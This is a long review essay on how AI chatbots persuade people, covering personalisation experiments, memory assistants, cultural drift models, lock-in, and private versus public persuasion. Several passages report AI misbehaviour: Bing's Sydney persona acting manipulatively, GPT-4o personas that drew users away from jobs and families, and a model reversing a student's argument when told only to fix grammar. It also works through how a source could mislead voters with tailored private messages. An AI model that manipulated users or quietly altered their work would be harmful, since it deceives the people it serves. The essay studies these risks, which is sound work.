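A model that is already answering someone can also use facts about them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people a side in a debate of about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

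Participants who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a person without the data. Compared with the same baseline, the odds were 22% higher against GPT-4 without the data and 16% lower against a person with the data, but both of these differences could easily be chance.

The figure of 81% combines the effect of the data with the difference between GPT-4 and a human. To isolate the data, one has to compare the two versions of GPT-4:

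1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49, or about 49% higher odds

The original article described this difference as statistically significant, but in September 2026 Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The plausible range runs from 3% lower odds to 128% higher, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published a month after the correction, still presents 81% as the benefit of personalisation.

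Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a much larger sample and obtained a more precise answer. They tried three methods:

- They gave the model the participant's initial rating of the issue and written reasons for it.
- They trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further facts, such as ideology and trust in AI.
- They used a second model with the same information to choose, from at least a dozen possible replies, the one most likely to persuade.

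Tailoring messages with personal data made them 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of tailoring added more than 1 point. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

The average conversation in these experiments moved opinion by 9.4 points, so the data made conversations about 5% more effective. A texting campaign that gets replies from 1.7% of voters would gain as much by raising that rate to 1.78%.

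Data on how a person reacts during a conversation might be more useful for tailoring a message than the person's fixed traits. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. In some conversations the model received these measurements after every reply, with instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. People moved towards the model's position in 25 of these 47 conversations, compared with 12 of 46 without the measurements.

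This is a large difference for such a small study, but it may not come from the measurements. The model was given the heart data and the instruction to adapt together, never separately, and the study didn't include a comparison with false readings. The model also asked fewer questions in those conversations, and a more assertive style could have had the same effect without the data.

### Why the experiments disagree

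Whether tailoring seems to work depends heavily on what researchers compare it with. On NATO, GPT-4's tailored messages were almost six times as persuasive as messages tailored to the wrong kind of reader, but a third less persuasive than the general message. A campaign would never send mismatched messages on purpose, so the general message is the better comparison.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political advertisements that fitted the reader's personality had a small but consistent advantage over those that fitted it less well. They asked people how persuasive an advertisement seemed, not whether it had changed their opinion, and people can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their vote.

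Wei and colleagues measured both how persuasive participants found an adaptive chatbot and how much it changed their opinions. While participants didn't know about the sensing, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. After the researchers told them, that advantage shrank to 0.3 points, but the study found no clear sign that the effect on their opinions had shrunk too. People who learn how a source adapts to them might therefore stop admiring it before it stops influencing them.

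Tailoring may also matter more when messages are short. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it could have been important to choose the argument that suited the listener. A model with room for ten arguments will probably include that one anyway. People also reveal their concerns as they talk, so facts from a survey may add little to what a model would soon learn from the conversation.

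Tailoring may add little because people may not differ much in which messages persuade them. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research in which political messages moved people in broadly similar ways whatever their demographic traits. If the strongest argument for sanctions is the strongest for nearly everybody, a source should find that argument and use it on everyone. However, most of this evidence concerns traits such as age, education and party. Two 60-year-old Democrats may have different reasons for opposing sanctions, and the survey data would not show those reasons.

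### Getting people to act

The results on opinions may not apply to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, these requests raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

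Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, with an effect of 16.2 points. The most effective, at 23.7 points, let the model choose and combine the other strategies during the conversation. This is a form of tailoring, but it beat the best single strategy by only 2.5 points.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from those who already did. Even just knowing whether each person already agrees might therefore help a source, because it could then argue with opponents and ask supporters to act. The experiments didn't test this, because they assigned strategies at random.

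A small average effect can also hide larger ones in particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect on turnout but did affect it in some subgroups. Tailoring depends on such differences, but researchers who examine enough subgroups will find some by chance.

Shops have the clearest reason to invest in tailoring, since they can see what people buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored product when a chatbot only listed such products first. When the chatbot actively promoted them, 55.5% did, even though the sponsored products were labeled and participants knew that the chatbot would promote some products. The experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came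 from tailoring the pitch to the shopper.

### Assistants that remember

Many AI assistants now keep notes on their users. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed personal relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. In one group, the chatbot remembered the previous conversations. In another, it had a profile of each person from a long survey, and in a third it had no personal information.

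People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or find it more competent. After the first conversation, both personalised groups were less inclined to take its advice than the third group, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so the instruction to personalise probably caused the difference, rather than any stored personal information. The gap later narrowed for the group with survey profiles.

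Memory may still have had some influence. In a task at the end, people whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions. The number of personal details they revealed also rose faster from day to day. Both results are tentative because the researchers looked at many outcomes and did not adjust these two for multiple comparisons. If the second holds up, a chatbot with memory would collect more personal details from its users partly because it already had some.

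The chatbot in this trial gave advice and did not aim to persuade anyone of a particular view. The assistant in the eight-week experiment on basic income did, but by the end it had interacted with its users for only a few months.

Developers are already working on systems for persuading the same person over several years. *MERIT* (2026) presents a memory system for this purpose, which records what has worked on the person and why. Its developers tested it on a dataset of such interactions. This test can show whether the system uses its records well, but not whether a real person would change their mind.

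### What nobody has tested

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation, and most of the others examined a single encounter. Larger, later experiments have mostly used facts that a stranger could collect in a few minutes. It is therefore hard to say how persuasive a system could be if it drew on years of conversations with someone.

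Such a system might have data on which friend a user trusts about money, which arguments have annoyed him and what he regretted after the last election. It could also overcome the problem Rand describes, because a user who changes his mind may mention it a week later. But the extra data might add very little, as happened when researchers tailored messages to several traits instead of one.

The experiments also don't let the persuader choose the topic or the moment. Researchers usually assign the topic at random, or at least choose the options, and the conversation starts when a paid participant is ready. An assistant could wait until a tenant's rent had just gone up before mentioning rent control. It could also avoid subjects on which a user won't change his mind and look for one on which he might.

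Suppose that an argument for rent control moves a tenant by 20 points in the week after a rent increase and by 5 points at any other time, and that one week in ten follows an increase. An experiment that starts in a random week will find an average effect of 6.5 points:

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5

A source that waits for the right week gets 20 points, about three times as much, with the same argument. These numbers are invented, and people's openness to persuasion may vary much less. To find out, researchers could give some people an assistant that chooses when to raise a subject and others one that raises it equally often but at random times.

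## What changes when one source speaks to everyone repeatedly

An assistant that can choose when to raise a subject can also raise it repeatedly. Most experiments so far have covered a single conversation or a few weeks of conversations, but people may consult the same assistant for decades. Over that time, it could talk to them as often as a parent or teacher does, without relying on others to pass on its message.

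In Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's models, culture changes fastest when one teacher addresses many learners, and much more slowly when children learn from their parents. Suppose someone in a city of a million people has a new idea, and every believer convinces one more person each month. The number of believers passes 100,000 in the seventeenth month. A source that talks to the whole city in the first month and convinces one person in ten reaches 100,000 sixteen months sooner. Everyone also hears the source's own version instead of a retelling.

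A single teacher's quirks spread as quickly as the lesson. If one teacher of a million children mispronounces a word, they may all learn the mistake. When a million parents each mispronounce a different word, most of the errors don't last, because children also hear other people say those words correctly.

### Misunderstandings that a conversation can correct

Luther took almost two months to answer the peasants' articles in print. A chatbot could have answered within seconds, but only if a peasant had told it what he thought Christian freedom meant. Any misunderstanding would stay hidden if he said "Thanks, that makes sense" and closed the window instead of asking "So can I stop paying my lord?"

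The source could ask people to explain the message in their own words, as some doctors do with patients. That would catch many simple mistakes, but the students in Barrett and Keil's study would have passed, because their human-like picture of God appeared only when they followed a story. An assistant that people use for daily tasks, such as writing a sermon or planning a budget, has a better chance of noticing this kind of error because it can see how they use an idea as well as whether they can repeat it.

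A source may also lose people's support by correcting them, as it can by writing more clearly. A source that wants to stay popular might therefore choose not to correct misreadings that people like.

### A source that keeps talking

As people retell an idea, it drifts back towards what they already expect, partly because the first speaker influences the chain of retellings only once. A source that talks to every new generation of learners keeps pushing against that drift.

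The earlier model of this drift needs only one addition. Beliefs are again positions on a scale, and μ is the average position that learners expect before they hear anything. They give weight w to what they hear and 1 − w to that expectation. Now let a share s of what they hear come from a source that always argues for position S, and the rest from other people:

next average = (1 − w)μ + w[sS + (1 − s) × current average]

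The average stops changing when the two sides are equal, which happens at:

long-run average = [(1 − w)μ + wsS] / [1 − w(1 − s)]

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real belief. They are based on μ = 0, S = 100 and w = 0.8.

| Share of learning that comes from the source | Average after one generation | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 4 |
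| 10% | 8 | 29 |
| 50% | 40 | 67 |
| 100% | 80 | 80 |

A source that supplies a tenth of what people hear moves the first generation by 8 points. The shift grows to 29 points because later generations also learn from people the source has already influenced. A source that supplies everything people hear has its full effect in the first generation, since people don't learn from each other. Even then, the average stops at 80 because every new learner starts from the same expectation.

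If the source stops speaking, the shift shrinks by a fifth in each generation. A population at 67 would fall to 53, then 43, then 34. A "generation" is one round of new learners, so it might last 25 years in a family but only three in a student society. The decline would be slower if years of exposure had changed what people expect in the first place, for instance because schools had begun to teach the source's view.

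The share of people's learning that comes from one source will differ greatly between subjects. An assistant might supply half of what someone hears about pension rules and almost nothing of what they hear about their own family. The model therefore suggests that a persistent source would have the most influence on subjects people hear little about from anyone else.

Chazelle and Wang (2019), in *Iterated Learning in Dynamic Social Networks*, analyse the same kind of learning, and their equation for the average belief is the same as the one above when there is no source. They also show how w depends on the number of messages each learner receives. If the learner's initial expectation counts for as much as one message, then w is 4/5 with four messages and 40/41 with forty. A source that supplies a tenth of the messages would move the long-run average to 80 with forty messages, compared with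 29 with four.

That calculation treats every message as new evidence, but a careful listener would not count forty repetitions of one claim as forty pieces of evidence. The repetition might be harder to discount if a chatbot made the same case in forty different ways.

In another of Chazelle and Wang's models, learners are never replaced. They keep everything they have learned, talk to one another and hear from a source with a fixed view at least once in every period of a certain length. All of them eventually agree with the source completely, whatever they believed at first. Chazelle and Wang call the source "the truth", but the proof requires only that its view stays the same. Agreement may take longer when people listen to many others, because this draws their attention away from the source.

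A source might move a society part or all of the way to its position, depending on whether the effects of repeated messages add up. People forget, and there is little evidence that repeated persuasion produces more change. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, more opportunities for persuasion brought no more change. But even the participants with the most opportunities averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of hundreds.

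Both models also assume that the source argues for the same position throughout. Companies replace their AI systems every few months, and a new version may have different habits and opinions. A company that wanted to push one view for 30 years would have to preserve it through perhaps a hundred versions and several changes of management.

### Words that people pick up from AI

Some of the best evidence that a chatbot can influence a whole population concerns words such as "delve". Editing by GPT-3.5 Turbo made the odds that a scientific abstract contained this word about 380 times higher. OpenAI presumably didn't care whether people said "delve", so if people began to say it more, they did so without anyone trying to persuade them.

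Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for such words in speech, where people can't paste in text from a chatbot. They have since extended the study to podcasts published up to April 2026, and it now covers 824,634 episodes that a computer program classified as mostly spontaneous conversation. The researchers built a synthetic control for each word, as Magness and Makovi did for Marx. They used other words whose use had followed a similar course before November 2022 to estimate how often people would have said the word without ChatGPT.

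Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcasts that contained "delve" was about 44% above the estimate. In education and business podcasts it was just over 30% above. The share rose by only 9% in a general sample and fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, although the rise was clear for only 13 of them.

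Then people began saying "delve" less. In the last six months of the data, its use was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. Newer models rarely used the word, so people were seeing it less, but that alone should only have returned it to its old level. Many speakers had probably learned that "delve" was a sign of AI writing and were avoiding it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than before, perhaps because fewer people had noticed them.

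An experiment by the same researchers shows how a chatbot's words could enter someone's speech. The 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two similar words, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

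People pick up words from AI much as they do from one another, but many more people talk to the same AI than to the same person. Yakura and colleagues simulated a social network in which one member never changed their choice of word. When that member had a very large number of contacts, the word spread much further than when they had an ordinary number, and it reached people who had no direct contact with them.

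The podcast study is limited to English and to people who appear on podcasts, who probably read more AI-written text than most. ChatGPT may also have affected the words in the comparison group. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found signs of a similar change in talks at machine-learning conferences, but those speakers are even less typical.

More importantly, a word is much easier to adopt than a belief. Saying "mug" instead of "cup" takes no effort, contradicts nothing the speaker believes and offends nobody. People dropped "delve" as soon as it began to affect how others saw them, whereas an opinion on abortion or immigration affects how others see the speaker from the start.

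### How AI changes what people write

AI can also change the opinions people express when they use it to write. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of that group used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of people without access. Heavy users took a neutral position 69% more often than people without access. They also felt that their essays were less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

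The researchers randomly assigned who could use the AI, but participants chose how much to use it. The people who let the AI do the writing may have been those with no firm opinion about money and happiness, who might have written neutral essays anyway.

A second test avoids this problem. The researchers took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three AI models revise them using a human expert's comments. The students' own revisions had changed the essays slightly and in various directions, while the models changed them more and all in a similar direction. One student had written that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct only the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

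Some of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure it. A common method turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, but *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that the result can depend first on text length. Abdulhai and colleagues partly used this method, but the reversed sentence about drawbacks doesn't depend on any measurement. AI affected style more than substance in an analysis of 880,000 texts described in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). The writing became simpler and more uniform, while the core content stayed the same.

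Small changes in content could still matter where writing leads directly to decisions. Software that detects AI writing classified about 21% of the reviews for a major machine-learning conference in 2026 as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI reviews gave scores a point higher on average than human reviews of the same papers, and placed less emphasis on the clarity and importance of the research. If every reviewer used the same few models, the field's standards could change without anyone arguing for the change.

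### The lock-in hypothesis

People's writing and opinions, which an AI system can influence, are also used to train the next one. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could entrench a society's beliefs, including false ones.

Suppose 100 residents each measure how fast a river is rising, with some error, and tell a chatbot the result. The chatbot combines the figures and reports back an estimate. A resident who measured 3 centimetres an hour hears an estimate that already includes her figure. She mistakes it for independent support, becomes more confident and tells the chatbot so. Its next estimate counts her first measurement again.

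In the mathematical version, a is the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief and b is the weight that each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. The outcome depends on a single product:

number of users × a × b

If the product is 1 or less, new measurements gradually correct the early errors, and everyone ends up with the right answer. If it is above 1, confidence in the early errors grows faster than new evidence comes in, and the group never reaches the truth. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are slightly above 0.1.

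Even an AI with hundreds of millions of users may not cause lock-in. Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each voice less weight as a group grows, and an AI should do the same. If it gives each of 100 users a weight of 0.01, the product is b. Lock-in then happens only if people trust the AI's belief more than their own, which is plausible for tax law but less so for whether they enjoy their job.

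The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion taken from an online debating forum. Another copy played an expert who summarised everyone's opinions and reported them back. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people had no other source of information, so this shows what the loop can do when nothing interferes.

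Qiu and colleagues analysed about 740,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT's models, held through another website, to measure how varied the ideas were in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards each time the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six estimates were in the same direction, but only two were clearly different from chance. They call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know what caused the drops. Users' questions might also have become less varied only because people had worked out what the chatbot was good for.

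Lock-in can happen without a persuader. In the river example, chance errors in the first few measurements decide what everybody ends up believing. But a company could exploit such a loop with little effort by slanting the AI's early answers, and its users would then mostly sustain the belief themselves.

All of this will become harder to test as AI use spreads, because researchers will have no unaffected group for comparison. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) adds that the AI models researchers use to measure a culture are now also changing it.

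### A persuader for every believer

Some writers on AI risk argue that persuasive AI could strengthen existing ideologies even if it converts few outsiders. A political movement or religion could give every member an assistant that answers doubts as they arise. The companies that run the most popular assistants could promote whatever views they favoured in the same way.

The earlier model of a church that corrects its members shows why this might work. In that model, 10% of those who held the official view drifted away from it each month, and the church won back 40% of those who had drifted, which kept the share holding the official view at 80%. If an assistant halved the drift and doubled the rate of return, the share would rise to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), or 94%. The Church spent years on one miller, Menocchio, but an assistant could talk to everyone in the country every evening.

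Members would have to keep using the assistant, and doubters may be the first to stop. Rival movements would have assistants of their own. One reply to the argument is that the views most likely to win such a contest already appeal to many people, so opinions might not end up very different from today's. This is more reassuring about factual beliefs than about values, because someone who wrongly believes that a bridge is safe may discover the mistake, but no event will show him that he cares too little about strangers.

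### Ideas that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they couldn't function without human participation. As AI replaces that participation, for example by producing and spreading much of a culture, all three could drift away from what people want, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

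Some harmful cultural ideas have been kept in check because the people who acted on them suffered the results. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, Nongqawuse, prophesied that the dead would rise and drive out the British if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. Her followers killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. The prophecy has no followers today. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) calls this general pattern a weak but real safeguard, because ideas that ruin the communities that hold them tend to disappear.

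An idea that AI systems store and repeat to one another could survive without such a community, just as a virus that spreads mainly among birds can kill every person it infects and keep spreading among birds. Suppose each new believer in a harmful idea convinces, on average, only half a person more. Spread only by people, the idea soon dies out. But if AI systems convince 100 new people every month, those 100 will eventually lead to another 50, then 25 and so on, and the idea will gain 200 believers a month for as long as the AI systems keep repeating it.

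The Xhosa case supports this argument less well than it seems to. Most Xhosa survived, and there are more than nine million today. The prophecy lost its followers largely because people saw that the dead did not rise. This check would still work if AI systems kept repeating the prophecy, because people would know what had happened to those who believed it.

People are much worse at noticing slow or uncertain harm. Bloodletting lasted for centuries, and Chinese emperors kept taking poisonous elixirs of immortality long after the first deaths. Ideas like these survived when only humans could pass them on, so the old safeguard never protected well against them. AI might add most to this kind of harm, for example by spreading a belief that leads people to waste a tenth of their income for life.

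It is also unclear why ideas that spread well among AI systems would be bad for people. The ideas might just be strange, in which case people would have no reason to adopt them. As long as people have money and votes, they can also choose AI systems that are good for them. Sahoo answers that culture shapes what people want, so they may come to choose the harmful system gladly. That is possible, but it makes the claim hard to test, because people's satisfaction would not be evidence either way. Researchers could at least ask people what they want from their lives before they start relying on an assistant, then ask them years later what they think of their earlier answers.

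Competition between communities might provide another safeguard. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) modelled people who either let AI do their creative work or use it only for advice. Those who hand over the work do better individually at first, so others copy them. But their results are all alike, which leaves fewer unusual successes to learn from. After 18 rounds of learning, a population that uses AI only for advice overtakes one that hands over the work. In the model, competition between groups can therefore favour using AI only for advice, provided people learn mostly from their own group. That condition would be harder to meet if everyone consulted the same assistant.

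### Chatbot personas

Some chatbot personas have already spread with help from both people and machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became emotional and manipulative and called itself Sydney. Users tried to bring Sydney out, journalists wrote about it, and their articles became potential training data for other companies' models. Sahoo reports that researchers easily got some of those models to behave like Sydney, and concludes that the training process spread the persona without human help. But the transcripts were available for training only because people found them fascinating enough to publish.

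In 2025, some users who had long conversations with ChatGPT, often with the model GPT-4o, came to believe that they had awakened a conscious being. It typically had its own name and talked about spirals and recursion. Some of these users posted its messages online, along with prompts that others could paste into their own chatbots to call up a similar character.

These personas fit the worry about harmful ideas in some respects. A few users neglected their jobs or families for them, and the prompts let a persona reappear in a new conversation after its first user had lost interest. But their similarity is weak evidence that they spread from one user to another. The same model was talking to thousands of people and could have produced much the same character for each of them separately, just as unrelated societies took up bloodletting. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would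 need to know how many users had seen someone else's persona before their own appeared.

The personas seem to have won over only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, and they depended on a model that one company controlled. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people lost a companion overnight, much as Coughlin's listeners lost their priest when his archbishop intervened. Unlike those listeners, paying customers got their companion back within days, because loud protests from users led OpenAI to restore the model.

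## What happens when people compare messages and rivals reply

Many of the users who persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o had complained on public websites, where they could see how many others were angry. If they had written to OpenAI privately, they would not have known whether anyone else cared, and some would probably not have complained.

*Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) calls it a "coordination problem" when people want to act only if others act too. Protesters, for example, are safer in a crowd too large for the police to arrest. Solving such a problem takes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An email invitation that lists all the recipients creates common knowledge of who is invited. If the invitation is sent by blind copy, recipients can't tell who else got it. Likewise, someone talking privately with a chatbot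 can't tell who else has been told the same thing.

### Why agreement may not lead to action

In a hypothetical building of 100 tenants, each would withhold the rent only if at least 50 tenants did, since the landlord can't evict half the building. An assistant talks to them one at a time and convinces 80 that a rent strike is justified. But each of the 80 guesses that only about 20 others agree, so all 100 pay their rent.

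The assistant could then tell each of the 80 how many they are. One of them, Ana, believes it. But if she thinks the others still believe the number is 20, she will expect them to pay, so she pays too. The assistant can add that it has told the others, but she can't see those conversations and has to take its word. A show of hands in the courtyard removes this doubt immediately, because everyone sees the hands and sees everyone else looking at them. A speaker there who convinced only 60 tenants could therefore start a strike, even though the assistant convinced 80 without starting one.

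Nobody in the courtyard has to work out whether Ana knows that Ben knows that she knows. Chwe points out that two people can establish this mutual knowledge just by making eye contact. He also notes that governments afraid of rebellion censor mass meetings, flags and even graffiti, which show people that others have seen the same message.

Social norms can survive because people lack common knowledge of what others think. In a 1972 survey that Chwe cites, 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72% believed that most white people in their area did. A source that privately persuaded the 15% to oppose segregation might have left people just as afraid to object to it. Publishing the survey widely could have weakened the norm without changing anyone's opinion of segregation.

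Common knowledge helps less with a free-rider problem, where people would rather leave the effort to others. In some boycotts, for example, a shopper who loves a brand of coffee may hope that everyone else gives it up, and learning that thousands have done so gives him no reason to join them.

### Private messages before a vote

A secret ballot requires much less coordination, because people can vote for what they prefer without knowing what their neighbours will do. Private messages can even give a source an advantage in such a vote. Economists study this with models of Bayesian persuasion, in which a source decides in advance what it will report in each situation. The audience knows this policy and uses Bayes' rule to work out what a report implies.

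In an invented example, an engineer knows whether a proposed bridge is worth building, and a committee of three thinks there is a 30% chance that it is. Each member votes for the bridge if they think that chance is at least 50%. The engineer earns a fee if two of them vote for it. An honest engineer would earn the fee 30% of the time.

If the engineer has to make one public report, the best policy is to recommend every good bridge and three in seven of the bad ones:

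chance that a recommended bridge is good = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 50%

That is just enough to win the vote, so the committee approves a bridge 60% of the time. With private reports, the engineer can do better. He recommends a good bridge to all three members. For nine in fourteen of the bad ones, he recommends the bridge to two members chosen at random and advises the third against it. Each member still hears a recommendation for only three in seven of the bad bridges, so it remains just as believable. But the engineer now wins more often:

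0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 75%

The public report misled all three members when two votes were enough. Private reports let the engineer mislead just the two he needs each time, so he can do it more often before the members stop trusting him. With 101 voters instead of three, private reports would succeed 89% of the time and a public one still only 60%.

Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, analyse this kind of problem for a source that can send each person a separate signal. They assume that no recipient gains or loses from what the others do. Private signals can't do worse than a public one, because the source can send everybody the same thing, but sometimes they do no better. For example, if the bridge needed all three votes, the engineer would succeed 60% of the time with either kind of signal. According to *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2016), Arieli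 and Babichenko also worked out exactly when a public signal performs as well as private ones.

*Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) shows that private channels remain best for a source even when people care what others will do. The model assumes that everyone knows the source's policy, which is why its result differs from the example of the tenants. If Ana knew that the assistant told every tenant the same thing, its private message would work as well as a notice in the courtyard. People who use a real chatbot seldom know what it tells anyone else.

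### When people compare notes

The engineer's private reports fail if the committee members unexpectedly compare them. The engineer advises at least one member against each bad bridge and never advises anyone against a good one, so the members can tell the two apart. The engineer's success rate then falls to 30%, half of what a single public report would have achieved.

An engineer who expected the members to talk would go back to the public report and succeed 60% of the time. Private reports offer no advantage even if only two members always tell each other everything, because those two will vote the same way and together they are a majority.

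Babichenko and colleagues prove that a source is restricted when one person sees everything that another sees. Partial leaks do no harm in their model, because the source can split a message into pieces that mean nothing separately, as some encryption methods do. This works for recipients who calculate perfectly, but real people who discover that a source has told them opposite things may stop believing it. In September 2012, a magazine published a secret recording of Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president, and the whole country learned that he had privately told wealthy donors that 47% of voters depended on the government and would support his opponent whatever happened.

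A source that speaks to everyone has many more chances to be caught contradicting itself. Suppose it talks to a million people about a new tax, and one user in 100,000 posts a screenshot. About ten of its answers will become public. If it praises the tax to half of those people and condemns it to the rest, both versions will almost certainly appear. But few people may see the screenshots, because most posts never spread beyond the person who first shares them. A contradiction is much more likely to hurt the source if a journalist notices it.

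When a source tells everyone the same thing, conversations between friends can help it. In *Persuasion on Networks* (2020), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model people who can either follow a source themselves, at some cost, or rely on friends for its news. A more biased source persuades its followers more strongly but attracts fewer of them. The source's optimal level of propaganda is highest when news either never passes between friends or almost always does. When news passes only some of the time, people have less reason to follow the source themselves, but its message may not reach them through friends. Sonin's *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks* (2025), which models censored news, finds that manipulation has less impact when little information passes between people.

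*Persuasion in Networks* (2024) looks at people who pass on a message only if it has persuaded them. In that case, a source that doesn't mind taking risks generally does better by sending a public message than by relying on the network to spread it. The exception is when sceptical people have sufficiently more connections than others, because persuading a well-connected sceptic spreads the message to many more people.

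### When a rival answers

Now suppose the engineer has an opponent, a ferry owner whom the bridge would ruin and who can commission his own study. Half of the bridges the engineer publicly recommends are bad, so the ferry owner has good reason to investigate every recommendation. The committee then approves only good bridges, and the engineer again succeeds 30% of the time.

In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica show that adding persuaders can't reduce the information people end up with, and tends to increase it, as long as each persuader can supply any evidence the others could and people see all the evidence supplied. The result is less reassuring if the ferry owner can't afford a study or the committee never reads it. A second engineer who earned the same fee might also have no reason to reveal anything more.

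In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye found that two competing senders together revealed more than one sender alone (*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*). But a few competitors may still leave a lot hidden. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models similar sellers who compete for the same customer by choosing how much to reveal about the quality of their offers. Each reveals more as the number of sellers rises, but they reveal everything only as that number approaches infinity.

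The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman ran experiments in which people read opposing political arguments. When people read two equally strong arguments together, the effects largely cancelled out. When the arguments came weeks apart, the later one tended to have more influence because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A rival can therefore limit a persuasive source's influence by replying promptly, but may do better still by making the last argument before an election.

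### Whether rival AI systems cancel out

Two AI systems that argue for opposite sides won't cancel out if one has a much larger audience. If each moves its own users by 10 points, and 60% of people use one and 20% use the other, the average still moves towards the larger one's side:

0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 4 points

The systems may also differ in persuasiveness. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues had people discuss universal basic income with one of two models. Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinion by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56, though some of that gap could be chance. They also cite *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) as evidence that Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

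Hackenburg and colleagues worry that access to the most powerful AI could decide contests that now depend on the strength of a case or the skill of its advocates. A campaign without that access could hardly compensate by hiring a brilliant speaker. The researchers estimated the effect of each of 275 human persuaders, and none matched the AI's average. The best, a coached debater, was 4 points behind.

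If both campaigns can use the same model, their efforts may cancel out and leave the supplier with considerable power. The supplier could refuse one campaign, or serve both and give one a slightly weaker version. If the model moved opinion by 13 points for one side and 12 for the other, neither campaign would be likely to notice, because detecting the difference would take an experiment with thousands of participants.

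Competition between suppliers also does little to counter persuasion that serves interests they share. Their assistants might disagree about taxes, abortion and foreign policy while all favouring light regulation of AI. Another company with the same interest would be unlikely to add an opposing view on that question. Users would have to hear the case for stricter regulation from someone who gained nothing from selling AI, such as a newspaper or a trade union.

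Cheap persuasion could also change what rivals aim for. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling group that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to shift opinion. If the group has no rival, it either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, where a small shift is enough to win a majority for whatever policy it wants next.

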